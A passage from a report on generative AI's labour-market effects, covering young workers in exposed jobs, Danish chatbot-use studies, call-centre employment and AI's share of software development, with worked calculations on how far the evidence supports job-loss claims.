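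This does not make full conversion likely. The best estimate is that exposed occupations gained slightly, and a fall of 4.6 percent lies about 1.8 standard errors away, so a test at the 10 percent level would probably reject it. The result is also sensitive to the number of simulated samples. An earlier calculation that allowed for trends from 2015 to 2019 excluded full conversion using 499 samples. With nearly two million, the bound settled at 0.38 and the calculation no longer excluded it.

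The result depends on the assumptions that every occupation responds to AI at the same rate, that employment trends unrelated to AI do not differ by exposure, and that the people in the time-use survey resemble those in the employment data. It also depends on displaced workers not moving into the comparison occupations, because that would widen the measured gap. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results.

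The most important assumption is that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, however, hours rose only about a quarter that fast, with a wide margin of error. If the same held for individual occupations, the difference in AI time would be about 3 points instead of 12.8, and full conversion would lower exposed employment by only about 1 percent relative to the rest, which no survey now available could detect. This is one reason why, as in the updating example, a null result should shift beliefs about lasting job loss only a little.

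### The recessions of 2001 and 2008

In a companion paper, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) ask whether young workers in the industries that now score highest for AI exposure also fell behind before generative AI existed. They use the same government employer records as Tucker and compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44.

The table gives changes in the logarithm of employment, where −0.10 means a fall of roughly 10 percent. It covers the 21 states with data for all three periods. The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries among young workers minus the same gap among older workers.

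| | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Young gap minus older gap | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The calculation for the recent period is (−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069), or about −0.18. The declines after 2001 and 2008 were almost the same size, and AI cannot have caused them.

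In 2001 and 2008, older workers in AI-exposed industries did no worse than older workers elsewhere, while the young fell well behind. Employers in these industries seem to protect experienced staff and stop recruiting whenever business turns down. This pattern weakens one of the best arguments for an AI effect, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues reason that a general shock to exposed jobs should also have hurt experienced workers, whose employment has held up.

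This time there was no recession. In 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the downturn, the same measure almost always stayed between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent −0.178 is far outside that range, so young workers in exposed industries fared about as badly as they would in a recession, even though the rest of the economy grew. AI is one possible cause, and a downturn limited to technology and professional services is another. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large, so the sector may matter more than the exposure.

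The decline appears later in the CPS, a household survey. Young workers in exposed occupations had hardly fallen behind by mid-2025, with a gap of −0.018, but the gap reached −0.127 between July 2025 and September 2026. This timing fits the spread of more capable AI better than it fits the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023. However, the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed, and the gap came from faster growth elsewhere. The gap also shrinks to −0.020, which is not statistically significant, when Meng and Chen give each combination of occupation and state equal weight. They conclude that the youngest workers' access to exposed jobs has probably narrowed, but that the cause remains unidentified.

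### Data that could separate the causes

AI, interest rates and pandemic over-hiring predict different things about individual employers, even though their effects look alike in totals.

| Cause | Where junior hiring should fall most | How the gap should develop |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Firms that use AI heavily, in the tasks it automates | Widens as use spreads, even when borrowing is cheap |
| Interest rates | Firms that depend on borrowing or investors, whether or not they use AI | Closes some time after rates fall |
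| Pandemic over-hiring | Firms whose staff grew far above trend in 2020–22 | Stops widening once staffing returns to trend |

To tell them apart, researchers need one set of records that follows each employer from before 2020. The records would have to show hires, departures and unfilled vacancies by age and occupation, when the firm began to use AI, how many hours its staff spend with it, and how the firm finances itself. ADP has the staffing records, but researchers cannot add information about AI use because ADP hides the firms' identities from them. The Census Bureau surveys firms about AI and also holds employer records that show workers' ages but not their occupations, so linking the two would be a useful start. Danish researchers can already connect chatbot use to individual workplaces. Meng and Chen suggest a simpler improvement. They want employment trackers to also report hours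 of AI use by occupation, which would replace their weakest assumption with a measurement.

Even linked records might not show whether AI reduced hiring, because firms choose when to adopt it. A company that has already decided to recruit fewer juniors may buy AI to help it cope, and its records would then show adoption followed by less hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross partly avoided this problem with telephone operators because the telephone company, not local employers, decided when each city switched. A comparable test for AI would need adoption dates that employers did not control, such as the day a supplier added AI to software its customers already used.

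In the meantime, the ADP series, updated monthly, offers a partial test. Interest rates have been falling and the pandemic hiring boom is more than four years old, so each further year in which the gap widens makes those two explanations less likely. A widening gap could still come from lasting changes such as remote work. A general recession would also make the test unreliable, because young workers in these jobs fell behind in the last two recessions Meng and Chen studied.

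## Danish workers who use chatbots

American payroll records show which jobs exposed to AI are shrinking, but not which workers use AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and linked the answers to official records. They could then compare users with non-users in the same occupation, rather than exposed jobs with unexposed ones.

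Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to answer a survey in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024. About 25,000 people from some 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers each time. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, personnel staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The researchers took their monthly earnings, hours, occupation and employer from tax records. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, but the researchers randomly varied the reward for answering and found that the results did not depend on how willing people were to reply.

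The 2025 paper follows the records to June 2024. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) extends them to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Use and time saved

By late 2024, 47 percent of workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots had used one for work, against 83 percent of similar workers whose employers did. Encouragement also went with a smaller gap between men and women, 5 percentage points instead of 12. The 2026 paper separates the kinds of support that employers gave:

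| Employer's support | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, a company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Users reported saving 25 minutes on a day when they used a chatbot. Averaged over all their working time, the saving was 2.8 percent, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. It ranged from 6.8 percent for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots to 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools did not. American users in the survey by Bick and colleagues reported saving about twice the Danish average.

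Controlled trials in some of the same occupations often found gains above 15 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute part of the difference to the choice of jobs, since the trials covered work that suits chatbots, such as writing and customer support. Danish workers in those jobs also reported the largest savings. Teachers, accountants and financial advisers reported savings about half as large.

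Chatbots also help with only part of a job. The typical Danish user opened one every third or fourth day and spent 5 to 6 percent of working hours with it on those days. Suppose a trial correctly finds that a tool cuts the time for a writing task by 30 percent. If writing takes up a tenth of a worker's week and the worker uses the tool for half of that writing, the saving is 1.5 percent of the week (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5).

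Employers' support explains some of the remaining difference, since reported benefits were 10 to 40 percent greater where employers encouraged use. But even software developers and marketing staff with that support saved only about 7 percent of their work time. The real gap with the trials may be larger than the reported one, because people who choose to use a chatbot probably gain more from it than the average person in a trial, and some experiments suggest that workers overestimate the time they save.

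### Where the saved time goes

In the 2025 paper, 80 percent of Danish users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. A quarter did more of the task that had become faster, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In the 2026 paper, about 8 percent of users without employer support had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 18 percent of those whose employers supported chatbots. About 42 percent of the new AI-related work was producing content, such as drafts and ideas. Checking AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35 percent, and fitting the tools into the workplace made up 26 percent. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

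Humlum and Vestergaard see the new tasks as a sign of the reinstatement effect. That reading is fair for a marketing team producing more campaigns, but less convincing for a teacher who checks homework for AI writing, which adds work without teaching the students anything extra. Tasks like the teacher's can use up the time saved elsewhere without raising output.

Workers may also take the time AI saves them as leisure on the job. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) conclude that workers in Korea mainly did this. They asked 5,512 workers in mid-2025 how AI had changed the time their tasks took and the amount they produced. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported a 3.8 percent cut in working time. But workers who saved more time did not report larger increases in output, and the correlation between the two was 0.008.

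The Danish answers suggest otherwise, but neither survey observed what people did. Workers may be reluctant to admit to longer breaks, and the Korean survey asked about output in each person's main tasks, so it could miss effort that moved to other tasks. If Suh and Oh are right, workers benefit from AI in a way that GDP does not measure, and their employers get little of that benefit.

### Pay and hours in the official records

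Danish workers who use chatbots earn about 9 percent more than comparable non-users if their employer encourages chatbots and 4 percent more if not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Economists had a similar argument about office computers. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used computers at work earned more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 that people who used pencils at work also earned more, as better-paid workers tended to use both.

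Humlum and Vestergaard therefore use difference-in-differences, as the telephone study did, to compare how users' and non-users' earnings changed after November 2022. They found no clear difference in earnings, hourly wages or hours. The 2025 paper rules out average effects larger than 1 percent up to June 2024, and the 2026 paper rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users and people who reported saving over an hour a day did no better than others. None of the 11 occupations showed a clear effect either, but the margins were much wider for single occupations, generally about 6 percent in the 2025 paper.

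These limits are narrow enough to rule out a 2.8 percent raise, which would have matched the full value of the time workers said they saved. But a limit of 1 percent still allows up to about 36 percent of the saving to reach pay (1/2.8), and a limit of 2 percent allows up to about 71 percent (2/2.8).

The much lower figure that people usually quote, 3 to 7 percent, comes from the survey. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether chatbots had changed their earnings and by how much, then compared the answers with the time each person reported saving. About 97 percent said their earnings had not changed. If 3 to 7 percent of the time saved shows up in earnings, someone who earns 40,000 kroner a month and saves 2.8 percent of working time gains about 34 to 78 kroner a month. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the official records are not precise enough to confirm such a small effect.

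Workers' pay usually reflects part of a gain in productivity. The 2025 paper cites a Swedish study in which pay reflected 26 percent of changes in an individual worker's productivity, and other research that found 5 to 15 percent for firm-wide changes. The share may be lower for chatbots because many people adopted them without their employer's involvement. An employer who doesn't know about the saved time has no reason to raise pay, and an employee may hesitate to mention it. The saved time may also be worth little until the firm reorganises work around it, as with electric motors. The reported share was higher where employers encouraged chatbots, which fits both explanations.

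The Danish studies cannot show whether employers kept any gain, because the researchers had firms' financial accounts only through 2022. Flat pay is consistent with higher output and profits, but also with no extra output.

The records do show one change among users. By December 2024 they were working more in their latest occupation than non-users were, by about 4 percent of a full-time job, which means that more of them had recently switched. Many had moved into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people do jobs they lack experience in, but note that people who are new to a job may simply find chatbots more useful. The faster earnings growth is weak evidence of a benefit from AI because the comparison group is other workers in general, and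 people often change occupation for better pay.

### Young workers and employers that encourage AI

Denmark has lost early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, much as the ADP records show for the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces did. The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of employment at those workplaces, relative to the rest.

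Early-career workers held about 8 percent of jobs in the exposed occupations, and that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the fall, less than a quarter.

That calculation assumes that chatbots cost no early-career jobs at workplaces that did not encourage them, although 47 percent of workers there had used one. Suppose instead that the loss grows in proportion to the share of staff who use chatbots:

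1. Encouragement raises that share by 36 points, from 47 to 83 percent.
2. The largest loss the data allow for those 36 points is 0.33 points of early-career employment.
3. Across all workplaces, about 62 percent of staff have used a chatbot (0.43 × 83 + 0.57 × 47).
4. The largest possible loss overall is then about 0.57 points (0.33 × 62/36), nearly the whole decline.

The best estimate is still close to zero, so other causes are more likely. But the 0.14 figure makes the evidence against AI as the cause look more decisive than it is.

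Meng and Chen use the same result to estimate how much of the saved time employers could have turned into job cuts. If all the cuts fell on young workers, the Danish data are consistent with employers having turned roughly a third of the extra time saved at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use into job cuts, but not all of it. The finding on total hours at these workplaces is weaker. It rules out changes above 2 percent, but the additional users saved only about 1 percent of hours, so it doesn't rule out employers having turned all of that time into job cuts.

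### Tasks lost and created across Europe

Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations may not be typical. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024. Across all occupations, 12 percent used generative AI at work, with shares ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. About 24 percent of workers said technology of any kind had removed some of their tasks, and 34 percent said it had created new ones.

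AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to report lost tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones. But AI may spread fastest in jobs that are already changing, so Henseke sorts workers who use computers into 344 groups by broad occupation and country, and tests whether groups with more AI users report more change. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the share of workers reporting each change when AI use is 10 points higher.

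| | Lost tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +1.9 | +6.5 |
| Adjusted for occupation | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| Adjusted for occupation and country | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Same, using only predicted AI use | −2.5 | +1.0 |

The last row counts only the AI use predicted by an occupation's exposure to AI and by how common AI is elsewhere in the country. This leaves out groups that took up AI because their work was changing anyway. Neither figure is statistically significant, and Henseke concludes that early AI use had no detectable average effect on tasks lost or created.

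The link with lost tasks almost disappears once the comparison is within occupations. A smaller but statistically clear link with new tasks remains after adjusting for occupation and country, and disappears only in the last step. The final estimate has a wide margin, from about −2.2 to +4.2 points. If 8 to 18 percent of users take on new tasks, as in Denmark, 10 more users in every 100 workers would raise the share reporting new tasks by 0.8 to 1.8 points. That is well inside the margin, so the European result does not contradict the Danish one. The survey also counted people who tried a chatbot once a month the same as people who used it all day, which makes effects harder to find.

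### Early tools and a flexible labour market

The Danish and European figures cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered questions and drafted text. AI agents that carry out long tasks unaided came into wide use later. In the American household survey, young workers in exposed jobs fell clearly behind only after mid-2025, and the Danish records end before then. The two years in the Danish result are counted from ChatGPT's release, and the survey did not record when each person began using a chatbot. Earnings grew no differently for people who already used chatbots in late 2023, but even they had used them for at most about two years.

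Denmark is a good place to look for early effects. Employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as in the United States, and most of the workers studied negotiate pay every year, so job cuts and raises could both happen quickly. But Denmark also has generous unemployment insurance and retraining, so the same job loss would probably do more harm to an American worker.

### Effects on people who do not use chatbots

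Comparing chatbot users with non-users, like comparing cities in the telephone study, cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard check for such an effect in several ways. The 11 occupations' share of Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

These checks make a large general effect on pay unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about recruitment. The survey went only to people who already had jobs in the 11 occupations, so it missed applicants who weren't hired. Any firms that stopped recruiting because they expected to use AI, but had not yet encouraged anyone to use it, would also count as non-adopters, and this would hide a similar drop in hiring at adopters.

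## Customer support and call centres

Customer support staff were among the Danish workers who said chatbots saved them the most time. The best-known workplace study of generative AI was also done in customer support. AI can now serve some customers without a worker. The number of people working in call centres worldwide has begun to fall after more than a decade of growth.

### What AI does in each task

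A support agent has to work out what is wrong, find the answer, keep the customer calm and record the case. Suppose a shop owner cannot log in to payroll software. The agent asks questions to learn whether the owner has mistyped a password or lost access to the account. The agent then looks up the fix, reassures the owner, who has staff to pay that afternoon, and writes a note for the next agent.

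| Task | What AI can do alone | Where AI assists an agent | What mostly stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Recognise standard requests, such as a late parcel | Suggest a diagnosis | Unusual or badly described problems |
| Finding the answer | Follow set procedures, such as an exchange | Suggest replies and link to the manual | Exceptions that need judgement or authority |
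| Calming the customer | Very little | Suggest sympathetic wording | Customers who are already angry |
| Recording the case | Transcribe the conversation | Draft the note | Checking the note |

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tested both kinds of AI in randomised trials on its Taobao marketplace. In early 2024 it gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Generative AI in Action* that using the suggestions cut the time to identify a problem by about 28 percent but shortened the whole chat by only 4 percent. Diagnosis took 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave higher ratings when agents used the assistant, but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the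 best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose.

In August 2024 Alibaba tried a system that answered customers itself while a worker supervised. It attempted only standard problems, about 6 percent of chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,069 of the system's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

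| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Rating, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Worker took over a problem the AI could not solve | 44% | +19% | no clear change |
| Worker chose to take over early | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Worker took over after software detected frustration | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |

The AI therefore finished about 2 percent of all chats alone (0.35 × 0.058). Customers rated those chats much lower than human ones but were no more likely to contact support again, so they probably disliked how they were served more than the answer they got. When a worker took over from the AI after a customer had become frustrated, the chat usually still went badly. Workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in those chats than in other takeovers, perhaps because they thought they could no longer satisfy the customer.

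AI agents have become much more capable since 2024, so they can probably finish a far larger share of chats, though customers may not like those chats any better.

### An assistant that helped novices most

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Their chats averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies and relevant technical documents based on the chat.

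The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Because two trainers taught everyone in small groups and the budget was limited, agents on the same team started months apart. The three economists could therefore use difference-in-differences, with agents who did not have the tool yet as the comparison group.

Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, but the first group had already been resolving 2.0 before getting it. After adjusting for such differences, the economists put the gain at 0.30 issues an hour, or 15 percent. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent. The most skilled fifth showed no clear gain in speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did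 not. People still quote the first draft, from April 2023, which put the gains at 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices.

The economists think the tool spread the habits of the best agents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to those of top performers, who tend, for instance, to ask more questions before they offer a fix. Managers found such habits hard to teach in a weekly meeting. Two further findings support this explanation:

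- The wording of weaker and stronger agents grew more alike once they had the tool. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61.
- Agents who had used the tool for several months still worked faster than before when it broke down, which suggests that they had learned from it.

Neither finding is conclusive, because changes in what customers asked about could have affected the wording, and breakdowns were rare. But the rollout is strong evidence that the assistant raised output at this company.

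The result describes an early tool that only made suggestions, so it is a poor guide to systems that answer customers themselves. The company's products were also fairly stable, which suits a model trained on old conversations. The economists had no data on wages or hiring, but they calculated that the company could deal with the same number of issues using 12 percent fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut those hours depends on how much demand for support rises as support becomes cheaper. Better support might persuade more customers to get in touch, but cheaper help probably does not much increase the number of people with a payroll problem.

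The assistant may also have reduced turnover, which is good for agents who have jobs but leaves fewer openings for applicants. Among agents with less than six months' experience, its use was associated with a 40 percent fall in the rate of leaving, though the company may have given it to people it expected to stay.

### Where call-centre employment is falling

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

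Revelio also looked at where call-centre workers in middle-income countries go when they change jobs. Only 10.8 percent of those who move reach technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), software or data work, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. That resembles what happened to the telephone operators who found new occupations. But Revelio's figures include people who left for reasons unrelated to AI, so they do not measure AI's effect on these workers.

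American employment in customer service has fallen too. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official counts of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 more recently, a fall of 3.7 percent. It puts staff turnover at 30 to 45 percent a year. At 30 percent, about 860,000 people leave each year. Employers could therefore have cut those 106,000 jobs without layoffs by leaving one in eight vacancies unfilled for a year.

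The age of the workers affected fits that explanation. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) use Current Population Survey data to June 2026 and score how much of each occupation's work AI could do as the technology advanced from chatbots to agents. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each 12-point rise in that score, on a 100-point scale. Office support accounts for most of the decline, and customer service accounts for a large part of the office support decline.

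Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers were probably hiring fewer beginners. The losses were concentrated among young people without degrees, so research on recent graduates, such as Fairlie and Wu's, would miss most of them. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation removes up to half of it.

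### Why Philippine employment still grew

The Philippines is one of the largest centres of outsourced support. Its contact centre and business processing industry reports that it added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4 percent, and now employs 1.68 million (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026).

Call-centre employment can fall worldwide while it rises in one country. Suppose 15 of every 100 call-centre workers were in the Philippines at the peak. If their number then grew by 10 percent, to 16.5, while the world total fell from 100 to 94.7, the number in the rest of the world would have fallen by 8 percent, from 85 to 78.2.

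The two figures also count different things. The Philippine total includes business processing, such as handling medical claims or accounts, so it could rise even if the number of people answering calls fell. It covers 2025, whereas Revelio's steepest decline came in 2026. The Philippine figure comes from the industry's own association, which has an interest in reporting growth. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which some workers never create and others update late.

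AI may even be moving work towards the Philippines. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant made agents' English read more like a native speaker's, and that Philippine agents improved more than American ones. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. In eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers*, the co-founder of Sanas, whose software makes offshore agents sound American, says it has helped create thousands of jobs in India. The co-founder has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible that easing language barriers would move work offshore.

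*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported in July, however, that growth in Philippine jobs has slowed while the industry's revenue has kept rising. The wider outsourcing industry, which employs 1.9 million people, once aimed for 2.5 million by 2028, which would require growth of 9.6 percent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4 percent a year. The Straits Times says the lower figure partly corrects an unrealistic target. It adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI, but industry totals cannot show whether it would have been.

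### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that outsourcing firms employed those agents and would assign them to other clients. Klarna's saving therefore did not necessarily mean that 700 people lost their jobs, although the outsourcing firms would need fewer recruits.

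In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using the assistant for most chats, although critics of AI often cite the hiring as a reversal. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents.

Salesforce made a larger cut and has not announced a similar change of course. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said in September 2025 that the software company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce said its AI agents had lowered the number of cases, and that it had stopped filling many vacancies and moved hundreds of employees to other work. Salesforce sells those AI agents to other companies, so the announcement also promoted its own product.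 Klarna also had reason to look efficient, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its claims.

Cuts on that scale seem unusual. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, reported by DMG Consulting, only 20 percent of customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. Gartner also predicted that half of the companies that cut support staff would rehire by 2027.

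### AI and the rival explanations

Offshoring can explain job losses in rich countries but not a fall in the global total, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila is still counted. Revelio also finds that call-centre employment in middle-income countries has stalled or declined since ChatGPT's release, whereas offshoring should have raised it. Offshoring could still account for some of the measured global decline if workers in Manila are less likely than those in Ohio to have online profiles.

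A general slump in demand does not explain the decline well either. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved with other office and administrative jobs, but since then other white-collar employment there has kept growing. In the United States, customer service job postings are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level while postings overall are above it, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. A slump limited to support is more plausible. Companies needed more agents when online shopping surged during the pandemic, so some of the later decline may be a return to normal.

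Self-service is harder to separate from AI, because a company that replaces its help pages with a chatbot is extending self-service and adopting AI at once. Customers could track parcels and reset passwords online long before 2022, and online banking shows how far such services can reduce the need for staff. But call-centre employment kept growing while self-service spread, so self-service does not explain why employment began to fall when it did.

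The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the declines. They began in 2024, when Alibaba's system could complete only about one chat in 50 on its own. But AI assistants were already in use by then, and a 15 percent gain in output per worker would be enough to slow hiring if the number of enquiries stayed the same. The declines have deepened as AI agents improved, which is better evidence of an AI effect than when they began.

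In Gartner's survey, 20 percent of companies had cut staff because of AI. If they employed a fifth of all agents, and staffing elsewhere did not change, they would have had to cut about a quarter of their agents on average to produce the whole 5.3 percent decline. Salesforce cut more than that, but most companies probably did not. The survey may also miss companies that hired fewer people instead of cutting staff. AI probably caused some of the decline, and more of it in 2026 than in 2024, but the evidence is not enough to estimate a precise share.

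Outsourcing firms expect AI to do more. Revelio reports that TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. It also reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. American politicians are considering a bill and new telecommunications rules to discourage offshore call centres. Clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, so a fall in Philippine employment over the next few years would not by itself show that AI had begun to reduce jobs there.

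## Software development

Software developers, like chat support agents, work mostly in text. AI has an extra advantage with code because a computer can run a program to check whether it works. The companies that build AI systems use them heavily to write their own software, so their reports give an early view of how far a skilled office job can be automated. But these companies also sell coding tools and benefit when those tools look effective.

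### What developers hand over and what they keep

Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. The agents of 2026 work from a written instruction. If an online shop wants to accept payments in euros, an agent can find the files that handle payments, write the change and its tests, run the tests and fix whatever fails. The developer still has to decide which exchange rate applies to refunds and check that the new code won't charge anyone twice.

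Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from about a quarter in late 2024, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Google's engineers approve that code. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code.

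Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. The non-engineers may have attempted easier tasks, but the finding suggests that an accountant who understands the problem can now write a small program without hiring anybody.

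Research at the AI companies is moving in the same direction, but not as far. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

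OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

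When agents succeed at 46 percent of tasks, the share of time they save can be much smaller. If researchers gave agents 100 three-hour tasks, spent half an hour checking each result, and did the failed tasks themselves from scratch, they would work 212 hours instead of 300, a saving of about 29 percent.

| Success rate | Hours checking | Hours redoing failures | Total, against 300 by hand | Time saved |
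|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 50 | 63 | 113 | 62% |
| 46% | 50 | 162 | 212 | 29% |
| 25% | 50 | 225 | 275 | 8% |

Researchers also choose what to hand over, so the 46 percent applies to tasks they thought an agent might manage. The AI is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of it a day at list prices, about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but a firm that did could raise output per researcher a good deal without raising total factor productivity much.

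### Why lines of code mislead

In the same filing, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A few months earlier, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, put the figure at 8 times the average for 2021 to 2024. The baselines differ a little, but the multiple rose more than fivefold between the two reports, and the value of an engineer's day is unlikely to have risen that much.

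Code is closer to an input than an output. Customers pay for what a program does, and a developer who replaces 1,000 lines with 200 that do the same job has usually improved it. When code takes less effort to write, people also write things that were not worth writing before. Epoch AI ran into this problem when estimating how long people would have needed to write OpenAI's Codex software without AI. If a developer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, counting the hours avoided gives a saving of nine. But if the dashboard was worth only two hours of the developer's time, nobody would have built it by hand, and the real gain is one hour.

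Even a 90 percent share of the code can go with a modest gain in productivity, because writing code fills only part of the job. Consider an invented 40-hour week before and after a team adopts agents:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, testing and fixing code | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Reviewing changes | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Specifying, planning and meetings | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Total for the same work | 40 hours | 34 hours |

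The agents do three-quarters of the old coding work, but review time doubles, so output per hour rises by 18 percent (40/34). If review time had tripled, output per hour would not have risen.

Code review has become a bottleneck at many companies. *Vibe Coding* cites data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams by May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. Faros sells software to help with such problems, so it has an interest in reporting them, and its data can't show whether the extra incidents were serious. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if writing code became easier before checking it did.

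### From Copilot to METR's trials

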